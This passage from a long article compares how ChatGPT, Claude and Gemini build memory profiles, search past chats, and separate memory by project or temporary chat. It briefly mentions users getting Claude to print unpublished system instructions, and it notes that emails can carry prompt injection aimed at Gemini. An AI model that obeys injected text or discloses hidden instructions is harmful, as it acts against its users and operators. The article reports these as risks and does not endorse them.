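total cost = (updates × cost per update) + (chats × profile length × price per token)

This is a simplification because it counts the profile only once per chat. The model processes its whole context again with each message, though companies can avoid some of that work by storing the results for repeated text.

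If a user starts 60 chats a month, the model reads 240,000 tokens of profile over the month with a 4,000-token profile, and 60,000 with a 1,000-token profile. If the system updates the long profile every three days and the short one every day, it makes 10 updates a month for the long profile and 30 for the short one. The short profile saves 180,000 tokens of reading but needs 20 more updates, so the two designs use the same amount of compute if one update takes as much as reading 9,000 tokens. For a user who starts only 6 chats a month, the break-even point is 900 tokens. Daily updates are therefore hard to justify for light users, unless the system skips days with no activity.

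Khemani concludes that the companies made opposite choices, with OpenAI using more compute to read profiles and Anthropic using more to update them. The claim about reading seems right, but the claim about updating is less certain because a longer profile also takes more compute to rewrite. If each update covers only the chats since the last one, the system reads every chat once whether it runs daily or weekly. Claude's daily summary could then have used less compute for both reading and updating. If each update instead goes back over months of old chats, Khemani's conclusion holds.

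The update schedule determines how long ChatGPT or Claude keeps using old information. A change of plans takes half a day on average to reach a profile that is updated every 24 hours, and a day and a half if it is updated every three days. The profile's length limits how much it can include. At 1,000 tokens, a person's job, family, hobbies and current projects have to fit into about 750 words.

Khemani imagines that if computing cost nothing, a designer would have the strongest models update a 400,000-token profile every hour. Such a profile would omit very little, but it would also give the model a lot of irrelevant text whenever someone asked for a recipe. A bigger budget would therefore solve the problem of missing facts but probably make intrusive ones more common.

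### A trip to Turkey that never happened

In 2025 Khemani was choosing between holidays in Thailand and Turkey, and discussed them with ChatGPT in separate conversations. He and his partner then decided in person on Thailand, and he went there. He has never been to Turkey, but ChatGPT's profile of him listed both countries among the places he had traveled to in 2025, with overlapping dates.

The entry was never true, although Khemani treats it as a case of stale memory. When the model compressed two conversations about possible trips into a line about travel, it lost the difference between considering a trip and taking one. If Khemani later asked for suggestions of places he hadn't visited, ChatGPT might leave out Turkey, and he would have no reason to suspect an error.

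Khemani's email contained flight and hotel bookings for Thailand that could have helped correct the mistake, but he says ChatGPT doesn't use a connected email account to update the profile. He finds this understandable. It bothers him more that ChatGPT had two trips with overlapping dates and never asked about them. He calls this a product problem, not a technical one, because current models can easily spot such a conflict. But if ChatGPT asked, users would have to answer questions about their own memory file, which is work that automatic profiles were supposed to spare them.

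The June 2026 rebuild could make this type of error more likely when it updates past plans. If ChatGPT changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July" when July ends, but the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the memory becomes false rather than just outdated. OpenAI doesn't say whether the system checks for any confirmation first.

Khemani's story is a single case, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found a closely related error in an experiment with AI agents. They wrote pairs of long conversation histories in which an assistant suggests a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the suggestion in one version and ignores it in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later in the story, the agent should decline it if the user accepted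 the arrangement and ask first if the user didn't.

The researchers ran these histories through two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with its own memory system, and tested each on two models. Of the assistant suggestions that users had ignored but the agents still saved to memory, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user, depending on the agent and the model.

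Turning memory on made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored suggestion. At best, they handled both versions of a story correctly in 21% of pairs.

Information lost in summarizing explained only some of the errors. In a separate test, models received the complete conversations with nothing summarized, and 71% of the remaining errors occurred even though the evidence was there. Explicit labels helped. One model with step-by-step reasoning switched on got 7% of pairs right when its context listed only the suggestions, and 73% when the list also showed whether the user had accepted each one. If that carries over to profiles, an entry such as "considered Turkey, outcome unknown" would be much safer than "Turkey" alone and would add only a few tokens.

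The study did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its conversations were synthetic, most of its models were small and cheap, and an assistant's suggestion is not quite the same as a holiday the user brought up. But the conditions for such errors are common. In WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that users gave no response to 24% of the assistant's proposals. The study is also relevant to the profile loop because it shows that an assistant's own words can reappear later as a fact about the user.

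### A place name nobody asked for

A correctly remembered fact spoiled a picture Willison made with ChatGPT shortly after the April 2025 release. He gave it a photo of his dog sitting on gravel and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also the sea, a pelican flying past and a large blue sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives.

He asked why the sign was there. ChatGPT answered that it was meant to match the setting of the photo, and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He told it to remove the sign. The second picture kept the costume and had a background close to the original.

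ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence by itself, but the profile he printed afterward is stronger evidence. One entry placed him in Half Moon Bay, based on chats about local elections, restaurants, travel and "nature (especially pelicans)". Another described him as an avid birdwatcher particularly fond of pelicans. "Pelican" was the one unusual word in his request, and its link to the town in his profile probably explains why the town appeared in this picture and not in every picture he made. The name could also have come from the log of recent messages.

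Willison does live there, and the fact would be useful if he asked where to have dinner, so deleting or correcting the entry would not have been a sensible fix. The mistake was applying it to a picture of a dog. This was easy to notice because the sign was large and blue. It is harder to notice when a profile shifts the emphasis of a written answer, because the user has nothing to compare the answer with.

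### Whether a new chat should start clean

Willison also argues that getting good results from a language model is largely a matter of controlling its context, and that a profile he didn't write and couldn't see took that control away. He does many silly experiments with chatbots and doesn't want them to affect his work. When a model gets stuck on a programming problem, he opens a new chat to get rid of everything that has gone wrong so far. In *Claude Memory*, he calls this his "clean slate" approach.

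Willison later became somewhat less worried. When Khemani reported that the log of recent chats contained only the user's messages, Willison concluded that a failed debugging session would harm the next chat less than he had feared, because the model's bad ideas would not carry over. He also admitted that the details in his printed profile were fairly well chosen. He had been afraid that one conversation with a pretend Russian walrus would dominate the profile, but it was only mentioned.

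OpenAI argues that memory should carry over between conversations so that people don't have to introduce themselves every time. In its June 2026 announcement, the company wrote that conversations should start "from shared context rather than from scratch". Quartz reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has presented memory as the beginning of an AI that gets to know a person over their whole life.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows both the appeal and the drawback of memory. A user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights and several hawker centers, the city's open-air food halls. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife and photography, including a bird park and a night safari, and specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning. It ranks hawker centers last because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating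 alone. That ranking may suit the user, but it may also lead them to skip one of the best things to do in Singapore because of a complaint they once made about a different restaurant.

Here the answer mentions the seating preference, so the user can overrule it. Willison got no explanation for the sign until he asked. Continuity is easier to defend when an answer makes clear which remembered details it relies on. Those details are harder to identify when a profile runs to several thousand tokens, because many entries can each have a small influence.

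People also differ in how related their chats are. Someone planning a wedding over six months loses time whenever a chat starts from scratch. Willison moves between databases, pelicans and tests of what a model can do unaided, and any profile would contaminate those tests. He didn't want to turn memory off completely, because he writes about these products and needs to see them as ordinary users do.

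His workaround in May 2025 was to archive the silly conversations, which at the time seemed to keep them from influencing later chats. This may no longer work. As of late October 2026, OpenAI says on its help page that users who want ChatGPT to forget something should also remove it from their archived chats.

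## Past chats and personal data fetched by tool calls

Willison objected to ChatGPT's profile partly because he couldn't see what it put into his context. Claude's first memory feature only gave the model tools for searching old chats, and put nothing into the context itself. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it launched on 11 August 2025 for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans.

### Claude's two search tools

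The tools are called "conversation_search" and "recent_chats". In *Reverse Engineering Anthropic's Conversational Architecture*, Kim observed the tools in use to infer what the model sends to each one and what it gets back.

| | conversation_search | recent_chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds chats by | Topic | Time |
| What the model fills in | "query" (search words) and "max_results" (5 in Kim's example) | "n" (how many chats, from 1 to 20), "sort_order" (newest or oldest first), "before" and "after" (date limits) |
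| Typical question | What did we decide about the sofa? | What did we talk about yesterday? |

A topic search returns a link, the title, the time of the last update and an excerpt for each chat it finds. Kim estimates that each excerpt runs from about 500 to more than 2,000 tokens. Five excerpts would total about 2,500 to 10,000 tokens, so a single search can add more text about the user than ChatGPT's 4,000-token profile does.

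Suppose a user worked out a lentil curry recipe with Claude in October. In November they open a new chat and write, "What was that lentil curry we came up with? I need it for six." In the original design, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The context holds Anthropic's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's message. It has nothing about curry.
2. "That lentil curry we came up with" implies an earlier chat, so the model calls conversation_search with the query "lentil curry". It leaves out "came up with", which could match almost anything.
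3. The software returns two results. One is a chat called "Quick weeknight dinners", last updated on 14 October, with a recipe for two. The other is about a restaurant that serves lentil curry.
4. The system adds both excerpts to the context. The model ignores the restaurant and multiplies the quantities in the recipe by three.
5. The user sees that a search took place, reads the recipe and can follow a link to the October chat to check it.

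If the user had asked what they cooked last week, the model would have called recent_chats with date limits instead. It can call the tool several times to cover a longer period, but in late 2025 Anthropic's instructions limited it to about five calls. At 20 chats per call, that is about 100 chats, so a heavy user who asks for a summary of the whole year will get only part of it.

Outsiders disagree about how the search works. Khemani says that neither Claude nor ChatGPT really uses the standard method, which is to cut conversations into pieces, store a numerical representation of each, and look for those closest in meaning to the question. Kim believes Claude indexes whole conversations. Anthropic calls its method retrieval-augmented generation, which usually refers to the standard method but can cover any system that finds text and gives it to a model. Users can't tell from the results which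 method is used.

### When Claude decides to search

When Claude first gained access to past chats, it was supposed to look at them only on request. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* presented this as the main difference from ChatGPT. But the model has to decide what counts as a request, and Anthropic's instructions soon gave it wide discretion.

Anthropic leaves these instructions out of the system prompts it publishes. When Willison asked Claude about its context in September 2026, Claude listed the past-chat tools among several unpublished blocks of instructions. Users have got Claude to print a version of the past-chat block from late 2025, around the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tool names and parameters match what Willison and Kim found, so it is probably genuine.

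In that version, Claude should search when the user refers to an earlier chat or when earlier discussions would improve the answer. The reference can be indirect, as in "you suggested". "My project" and "the bug" also count if nothing in the current chat explains them. Claude should not search for general knowledge, news or a new topic that the message fully explains. If the message is too vague to yield a search word, as in "what did we decide about that thing?", Claude should ask what the user means.

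Later changes probably made Claude more likely to search past chats. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found new instructions from April 2026 for Claude to try a tool before asking the user for missing information, and to check for hidden tools before saying it had no access to something, including past conversations. Both instructions apply to all tools, but as a result Claude should less often say it can't see old chats when it could search them.

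### Who has Claude's search now

As of late November 2026, search is on by default for all paid plans, now including Pro. Free users have only the topics that Claude saves as they chat, which makes their version of memory nearly the opposite of the original one.

Claude doesn't search incognito chats, which don't appear in the chat history, and it is designed to skip any chat in which it used bank accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature. It also can't search across project boundaries. Companies that hold their own encryption keys can't use search, because Anthropic stores their conversations in encrypted form.

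Paid users now have search alongside other kinds of memory. According to the release notes, Claude switched from a daily summary to its current memory on 10 July 2026, about six weeks before the August announcement of editable topics. The notes describe the new memory as entries that Claude "reads and updates during your conversations". This may mean that Claude fetches memories when it needs them, but it's unclear whether it reads every topic in every chat.

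### ChatGPT's tool for past chats

When Rehberger tested ChatGPT in 2025, it couldn't recall specific conversations from a year earlier. OpenAI added a search tool for Plus and Pro subscribers in January 2026. TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* reports a first-hand test by a subscriber, who asked, "What was I asking you a year ago?" ChatGPT showed a "remembering" message and then gave a detailed list, including a run of questions about Nicolas Winding Refn's films. Before the update, it had answered similar questions with suggestions such as looking through the browser history.

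According to a post by Tibor Blaho, reproduced in Tech Edition's *ChatGPT gains full chat history search for Plus and Pro users*, the tool's internal name is "PersonalContextAgentTool" and it can reach back to the creation of the account. Khemani reports that the model writes a query and gets back summarized context. The word "agent" may mean that a separate model reads the old chats and writes the summary, but OpenAI hasn't described this step.

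A summary takes up less space than Claude's excerpts but can leave out what the user needs. In the curry example, a summary saying that the user made a lentil curry with coconut milk would be accurate but wouldn't help someone cooking for six. Summaries can also introduce errors like the trip to Turkey in Khemani's profile. An excerpt from his chat about Turkey would probably have shown that he was still deciding, although it couldn't have shown what he decided.

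ChatGPT links to the old chats, so the user can compare the answer with the original. OpenAI promised in its January release note, quoted in *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (Tom's Guide), that any past chat used for an answer would appear as a source. It no longer promises a complete list. Users can mark a source as not relevant, but OpenAI doesn't explain what effect this has.

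The conditions for a search have also broadened. The release note described finding details "when you ask", but by late October 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response. Depending on the plan and region, it can search uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as old chats. It may also add remembered details to a web search. A vegetarian who asks for nearby restaurants may then get results for a query they didn't write, and may never learn which places a plain search would have found.

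### Google's Personal Intelligence

In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini fetch information from past chats, Gmail, Photos, YouTube history and Search history. The connections to other Google apps are off by default, and users choose which ones to turn on.

These sources hold far more text than a chat history. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper (Venkatachary, 2026), says that Gemini 3 has a context limit of 1 million tokens and that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's solution, which it calls "context packing", is to select the information that seems relevant to a request, condense it and place the result in the context.

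Gemini finds the pieces by making tool calls to a new search engine for personal data. The engine builds on dense retrieval, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can therefore match a question about where the user is staying in Lisbon to a hotel confirmation that doesn't contain the word "staying".

In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the trip details, which should include the hotel and arrival time. It also looks up past restaurant reservations to guess what the user likes, and can add clues from photos, old chats, searches and YouTube. Gemini needs the hotel's address to answer the request, but the reservations are optional.

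Gemini separates general questions from personal ones, partly because fetching data takes time, and it answers the general ones faster. While it searches for data to answer a personal question, the user may see "Personalizing" and, on the slower models, can press "Answer now" to shorten the wait.

Google also limits how Gemini uses sensitive information. Gemini should avoid making assumptions about sensitive topics, such as the user's health, unless the user brings them up. Claude's rule limits what it saves, but that kind of rule wouldn't work for Gmail, because emails from a doctor, for example, are already in the inbox.

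Google trains its models on prompts and answers, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to produce the answers. Google says it doesn't train directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but a line from a private email could end up in training data if Gemini fetched it for an answer.

As of October 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes the feature as a beta for adults with personal accounts. It is available worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

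### The failures Google lists

Venkatachary's paper includes an unusually frank list of what goes wrong. It gives examples but no error rates.

| Failure | Google's example |
| --- | --- |
| "Tunnel vision" | The user likes coffee shops, so Gemini plans a trip to Australia around them |
| Another person's preferences | Gemini suggests heavy metal concerts because the user bought tickets for their brother |
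| Incomplete information | A summary of last month covers only a fraction of what the user did |
| Mixed-up dates | Gemini treats an application deadline as past when it is still to come |
| Misread relationships | Gemini takes the user's mother for their grandmother |
| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner |
| Purchases taken at face value | Gemini recommends the sequel to a book that the user returned |
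| Overlooked corrections | The user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse |

Google calls over-personalization "tunnel vision". In the Australian example, the information is correct and even slightly relevant, since someone who likes coffee shops would probably enjoy a few in Melbourne, but Gemini gives that interest too much weight and leaves too little room for the reef and the desert. In another of Google's examples, a user with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks. The user might want exactly those, or might want everyday socks, so Gemini could recommend a pair of each.

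The concert tickets show that it can be hard to tell whom a piece of information is about, a problem more common with personal data than with chats. Someone who writes "I'm vegetarian" to a chatbot is clearly describing themselves, but a receipt records only that somebody paid. Families also share YouTube accounts, so one person's history can contain a child's cartoons and a partner's guitar lessons. Gemini has to infer whose taste the data reflects, and it can get this wrong even when it has found the right email.

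Purchases cause a similar problem. A hotel confirmation is good evidence of a trip only if the user didn't cancel, and the search may miss a separate cancellation email.

The steakhouse example is worrying because correcting the assistant is the main remedy Google offers. Google says Gemini tends to miss corrections when the prompt is more ambiguous. This may be because a correction can be a single sentence in an old chat, while the inbox holds a dozen steakhouse receipts. A search for the user's favorite restaurants would turn up the receipts first.

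Emails also differ from chats in that other people write them. Anyone with the user's address can send text that Gemini may later read, including text written to manipulate it, an attack known as prompt injection. Google says it has made Gemini more resistant to such attacks but doesn't say how much more.

### Whether fetching keeps personal details out of unrelated answers

Claude's original memory design mostly kept personal details out of unrelated answers. If two users asked for a spreadsheet formula and the model didn't search their past chats, it had no remembered text about either of them, so memory couldn't make their answers differ.

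This protection weakens as the model searches more readily. The companies have described the conditions for using past chats in increasingly broad terms:

| Product and date | When it uses past chats |
| --- | --- |
| Claude, August 2025 | When the user asks it to |
| Claude, late 2025 | When the user refers to an earlier chat, even indirectly, or when earlier discussions would improve the answer |
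| ChatGPT, January 2026 | When the user asks for details from past chats |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | When the context is likely to improve the response |
| Gemini, October 2026 | When the context could be helpful for the answer |

Gemini's condition for fetching personal data excludes little beyond questions about facts and formulas, since personal information could help with almost any question about food, travel, shopping or work. Venkatachary writes that Google is moving toward using personal information as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction". A system built toward that goal will fetch often, and its designers evidently don't see fetching as a way to limit how much personal data influences responses.

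A search can also return more than the user asked for. Anthropic's late 2025 instructions include an example in which a search for quarterly sales projections returns a chat that also discusses a baby shower, and Claude is supposed to leave the baby shower out of its answer. But the retrieved text normally stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, so if the user later asks for gift ideas, Claude may suggest baby gifts.

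Some searches return results even when nothing matches. AI Toolbox's *How to Search Old Claude Conversations* (2026) describes a test of the search box that Claude users type into. A made-up string of letters still returned ten chats, because the box ranks chats by relevance and shows the top ones even if none are relevant. The model's own search tool may work differently, but if it doesn't, the model will have to detect when its top five results are all useless.

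The biggest change is that all three products now also keep other information about the user. ChatGPT and Gemini have background profiles, and paying Claude users have topics. An answer can therefore now use personal information even when the model hasn't run a search. A profile could also prompt a search. If it mentions a wedding in June and the user asks for a playlist, the model may search for the couple's favorite songs.

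Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* shows how hard it has become to tell these sources apart. When the writer, Amanda Caswell, asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini told her she would want something quick because she was going to a book fair in September to promote her novel. She says this sort of thing happened nearly every time, and that her work account, which doesn't use Personal Intelligence, gave better answers. The unwanted personal references stopped when she turned the feature off.

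This is one person's experience, and Caswell didn't systematically run the same questions through both accounts. It is still a clear example of what fetching is supposed to prevent, since a request for a chicken recipe has nothing to do with a book fair. She couldn't tell whether the detail came from an unnecessary search or was already loaded as part of Gemini's profile of her. She kept ChatGPT's memory on because, in her experience, it brought up old conversations only when she asked.

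### Missed searches and irrelevant results

The model may not realize that it needs to search past chats, or it may search for words that don't appear in the old chat. The search may also miss the right chat. In Kim's tests, about one topic search in ten failed, usually when the link between the question and the old chat was subtle or the terms were highly specialized. That figure is one user's estimate, and Kim doesn't say how many searches it is based on. Kim also found that the tools couldn't search the current conversation.

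When Claude's tool calls are visible on screen, the user can often tell these failures apart. Suppose someone asks about "the thing we wrote for the landlord" and Claude says it can't find anything. If no search appears, the user can tell Claude to run one. If a search for "landlord" appears, they may remember that the letter was addressed to a letting agency and suggest "agency" or "deposit" instead. If searches were hidden, they might conclude that the chat was gone.

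Claude's answers link to the chats it drew on, which makes irrelevant results easier to spot, and let the user delete those chats. If an answer about a work presentation cites a chat about a family holiday, the user can see what went wrong and tell Claude to ignore the holiday chat.

Gemini shows users less about the data it fetches. The word "Personalizing" indicates that it is using personal information, but not which email or photo it has found. Google says only that Gemini "will try to" mention or explain what it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't, though the answer may be made up.

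Visible tool calls don't help users notice a missed search when they weren't expecting one, since most questions don't need a search. For example, someone planning a team lunch might have told Claude about a colleague's nut allergy in the spring and since forgotten it. If Claude doesn't search past chats, nothing on screen will remind them of the allergy.

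## Memory limited to a project or switched off for one chat

A project boundary can keep a remembered fact out of a conversation, whether the assistant would have loaded the fact automatically or found it by searching. ChatGPT and Claude both offer such boundaries, but their default settings allow a lot of remembered information to cross them.

Take the vegetarian who develops menus for a steakhouse. They keep the menus in one project and a novel in another, and use ordinary chats for everything else. The assistant has learned one thing in each place:

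- In ordinary chats, it learned that the user is vegetarian.
- In the work project, it learned that no main course may cost more than $40.
- In the novel project, it learned that the narrator can't stand her sister.

The table shows which of these facts can reach a new conversation in each place, going by the companies' documentation.

| Product and setting | Ordinary chat | Work project | Novel project |
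| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, August 2026 | Diet | Price limit | Sister |
| Claude, November 2026, default | Diet, price limit, sister | Diet, price limit | Diet, sister |
| Claude, November 2026, "Use account memory" off in both projects | Diet | Price limit | Sister |
| ChatGPT, October 2026, default memory on most plans | All three | All three | All three |
| ChatGPT, October 2026, default memory on Enterprise and Edu | Diet | Diet, price limit | Diet, sister |
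| ChatGPT, October 2026, project-only memory in both projects | Diet | Price limit | Sister |
| Gemini notebooks, 2026 | No documented limit | No documented limit | No documented limit |

An assistant may leave a fact out of a conversation's context even when the rules allow it to use that fact. The Enterprise and Edu row applies when ChatGPT has saved the diet as a memory, not when the diet is only mentioned in an old chat.

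### How Claude's projects opened up

In August 2026, Anthropic described each project as having its own memory and summary, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. By late November, Claude used a project's memory together with the memory from ordinary chats. According to Anthropic's revised help page, Claude still saved new memories to the project but could now use them in ordinary chats too. Projects still did not share memory with one another.

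Details from the novel may still reach the work project. Suppose the user asks in an ordinary chat for a birthday message to their sister. Claude can draw on the novel there, and if it mistakes the narrator's feelings for the user's, it may save "doesn't get on with their sister" as a fact about the user. The work project can then read that fact. This is a guess about how the rules combine, not a reported case, but Anthropic doesn't mention anything that would prevent it.

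Turning off "Use account memory" on a project's page restores the old separation. Anthropic says this keeps the project's memory fully separate, so it should also stop ordinary chats from using that memory, even though the setting's name suggests that it controls only what comes into the project. Anthropic mentions no exception for projects that existed before the change, so anyone who set one up in the summer to keep a client's affairs apart may want to check the setting.

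A project either shares memory in both directions or not at all. A novelist might want Claude to remember their preference for British spelling in the project for their novel, but not to mention the narrator's sister in other chats. Anthropic doesn't describe a setting that lets memories into a project but not out, so the novelist would have to keep the project's memory separate and put the spelling rule in its instructions.

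Chat search has stricter limits than memory. In an ordinary chat, Claude can search only chats outside projects, and in a project chat it can search only that project. Claude may therefore remember the sister from a user's novel in an ordinary chat but be unable to find the scene she appears in. The user would have to open the novel's project and ask there.

Deleting a project deletes its memory, but memories from ordinary chats remain after those chats are deleted. Resetting memory for the whole account also permanently deletes every project's memory.

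### Default and project-only memory in ChatGPT

On most ChatGPT plans, including Business, chats in a project can draw on ordinary chats and on other projects, and ordinary chats can draw on the project. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* also says that on Plus and Pro, ChatGPT prioritizes the project's own chats and files. In the work project, ChatGPT should therefore normally favor the steakhouse over the novel, but it can still use the novel.

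An Android Authority writer with projects for health, creative writing, home improvement and other topics found that the projects "aren’t as segregated as they look". The forum user who kept getting theories from an unrelated conversation may have run into the same default.

With project-only memory, ChatGPT doesn't use saved memories in the project and can refer only to other chats in it. Chats outside the project can't refer to those inside. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* gives the example of planning a trip to the Florida Keys with a vegetarian. ChatGPT should recommend restaurants with good vegetarian options for that trip, but not every time the user wants dinner for the rest of the year. A saved fact applies everywhere unless its wording limits it, so a project is a convenient way to limit a preference to one occasion.

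Users can now change the setting after creating a project, though the change may take a few hours. When they switch to project-only memory, OpenAI removes the project's information from the memory that ChatGPT uses elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't explain how it does this when a model has condensed many chats into one profile. If a line about cooking drew on both the steakhouse project and an ordinary chat, it's unclear whether the line disappears, changes or stays.

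ChatGPT has no setting that applies project-only memory to every project. Project-only memory also requires the account's memory to be on, so someone who turned memory off because they didn't want a profile can't have ChatGPT remember things only within one project.

In Enterprise and Edu accounts, default memory lets ChatGPT use saved memories inside a project while the project's chats stay within the project, which is close to what the novelist would want.

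ChatGPT doesn't show a list of what it remembers in a project, so project memory is harder to inspect than the old saved list, though its boundary is clearer. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular conversation, the user has to delete the chat or, if the project's settings permit, move it out of the project.

A shared ChatGPT project must use project-only memory. ChatGPT also ignores each member's custom instructions and outside memories there. Otherwise, an answer might reveal personal details to a colleague, such as that another member is vegetarian or writing a novel. ChatGPT may still use anything one member adds to the project when it writes answers that the others see. The project stays project-only even after a workspace owner removes all the other members.

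### Gemini's notebooks

Google's nearest equivalent to a project is a notebook, which holds chats, files and instructions. Notebooks came to paying subscribers on the web in April 2026 (9to5Google, *Gemini app rolling out ‘notebooks’ to organize chats & files*, 2026) and to free users later that month. They sync with NotebookLM (since renamed Gemini Notebook), a Google tool for working with a collection of documents.

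According to Li's *Notebooks are now available for free Gemini app users*, Gemini considers all the chats in a notebook when it responds, but users can turn off this "notebook memory". The setting seems to control only whether chats inside a notebook inform one another, so turning it off could separate the notebook's chats from each other but leave them open to the rest of the account.

Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*, as of June 2026, calls a notebook a "dedicated, focused space" but mentions no limit on what passes between a notebook and the user's general memory. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in August, suggests that information can leave a notebook. Google saves notebook chats under the same "Keep Activity" setting as other chats, and Gemini's memory draws on saved chats. A detail from a notebook chat, such as the narrator's sister, can therefore probably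 end up in Gemini's profile of the user, though Google doesn't say so directly.

Since October, users have also been able to type "@Gemini Notebook" in any chat and ask about a notebook's contents (McNeal, 2026, *You can now manage Gemini Notebooks directly from your Gemini chats*). This is a sensible approach because the user decides when to bring a notebook into a chat. It would be more valuable if Google also let users keep the notebook's contents out of other chats the rest of the time.

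### How much one user's answers differ

Suppose the menu developer types "Suggest three dishes for Friday" in the work project and again in an ordinary chat. With a strict boundary, they should get three steakhouse dishes under $40 in the project and three vegetarian dinners in the chat. If both facts are available in both places, the assistant may suggest a mushroom Wellington for the steakhouse or add a target price to a dinner at home.

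A stricter boundary around a project tends to make one person's conversations differ more from each other and to keep more unrelated personal material out of each. This doesn't always hold, because the rules determine only what the model can read. If the model gives the project's own material enough weight, its answers in a project with a loose boundary may still be very different from its answers elsewhere.

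ChatGPT separates memory most strictly in shared projects, where it excludes every member's personal memories and instructions. Two colleagues who ask the same question there should therefore get similar answers, though they may get quite different ones in their ordinary chats. This separation also makes each person's conversations in the project differ more from their other chats.

In the steakhouse example, that difference is useful because "dishes for Friday" means something else at work. OpenAI recommends project-only memory for managing clients, to avoid "context spillover from other work". For a consultant with two competing clients, confidentiality matters more than relevance. If a figure from one client's project appears in a draft that the other client reads, correcting the memory afterward won't undo the disclosure.

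A closed project also blocks useful information. If the menu developer mentions in an ordinary chat that they'll be away from the 12th to the 20th, the assistant may still schedule a tasting for the 14th in the work project. They would probably notice that mistake, but they are less likely to notice when the assistant fails to suggest something useful. For example, someone who works with a steakhouse knows what its kitchen is like on a Friday night, but an assistant that can't see the work project has no reason to suggest setting a scene there.

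Most of what a strict boundary leaves out is easy to restore if the user knows it's missing. The user can restate dates in one sentence and put a preference for short answers in the project's instructions. An unwanted influence, such as a mistaken saved note, is harder to trace and remove. This favors strict boundaries for client work, fiction and anything shared. For someone planning a house move across a dozen loosely related chats, memory that carries over between chats probably saves more trouble than it causes.

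### Switching memory off for one chat

People who open a temporary chat may expect the assistant not to use what it already remembers about them and not to remember the new conversation. The products treat these as separate choices.

| Type of chat | Uses existing memory | Adds to memory | Stays in chat history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Personalized | Yes | No | Only if the user saves it |
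| ChatGPT temporary chat, Unpersonalized | No | No | Only if the user saves it |
| Claude incognito chat | Not specified | No | No |
| Claude chat with memory off | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini temporary chat | No | No | No |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these options deletes anything the assistant already remembers, and the next regular chat can use it as before.

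ChatGPT's temporary chats are the most likely to surprise people because they are personalized by default. To exclude memories, custom instructions and plugins, users have to choose "Unpersonalized" before their first message. Notebookcheck found both the personalized and unpersonalized options on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026, although OpenAI's release notes mentioned only the Plus, Pro and Business plans.

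If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT can then use it for memory even if it began unpersonalized. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy of an unsaved chat for up to 30 days. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety, whatever the user has chosen.

ChatGPT also has locked chats, which can use existing memory but don't add new messages to it while locked. If the user permanently unlocks one, OpenAI may use the full conversation for memory.

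In August 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for a way to keep a chat in the history without letting it use or update memory (*Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*). Claude had a switch for this by late November. In ChatGPT, the closest substitute under the October rules is a project with project-only memory that contains a single chat.

Claude's switch for turning off memory in one chat also stops the model from searching past chats and, inside a project, from using the project's memory. Users have to set it before the first message. Claude can still find the conversation when it searches from other chats. Someone who turns memory off to discuss a job offer may see Claude cite that chat weeks later, when they ask for help with their CV.

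Claude's search skips incognito chats, which users can start only outside a project. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days, and its owners can export them.

Gemini has had temporary chats since August 2025. They don't appear among recent chats or personalize later ones (9to5Google, 2025), and they exclude connected apps such as Gmail. Google keeps them for 72 hours.

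Turning off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat does less than the single-chat settings in ChatGPT and Claude. As of March 2026, Google says this stops Gemini from using past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps, but Google still saves the chat and can use it to personalize other chats. Unlike the ChatGPT and Claude settings, this one works partway through a conversation, although anything already in the chat stays in the context.

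Gemini can also redo a single answer through an option called "Try without personalization", which gives the user an unpersonalized version they normally lack for comparison. Small differences in wording may have nothing to do with memory, since two answers to the same question usually differ a little. But if the original chicken recipe mentions the book fair and the new one doesn't, it is fairly clear that memory caused the difference.

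## Memory in Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Le Chat

Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have also given their chatbots memory. Copilot can use data from Microsoft's search engine and browser, and Meta AI draws on what people do on Facebook and Instagram. Mistral promised that its assistant, Le Chat, would always show which memories it was using.

### Copilot and data from other Microsoft products

On 16 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) introduced memory in Copilot, its consumer chatbot. It promised that Copilot would note people's interactions and create "a richer user profile". That phrase could mean a background profile like ChatGPT's or just a growing list of notes.

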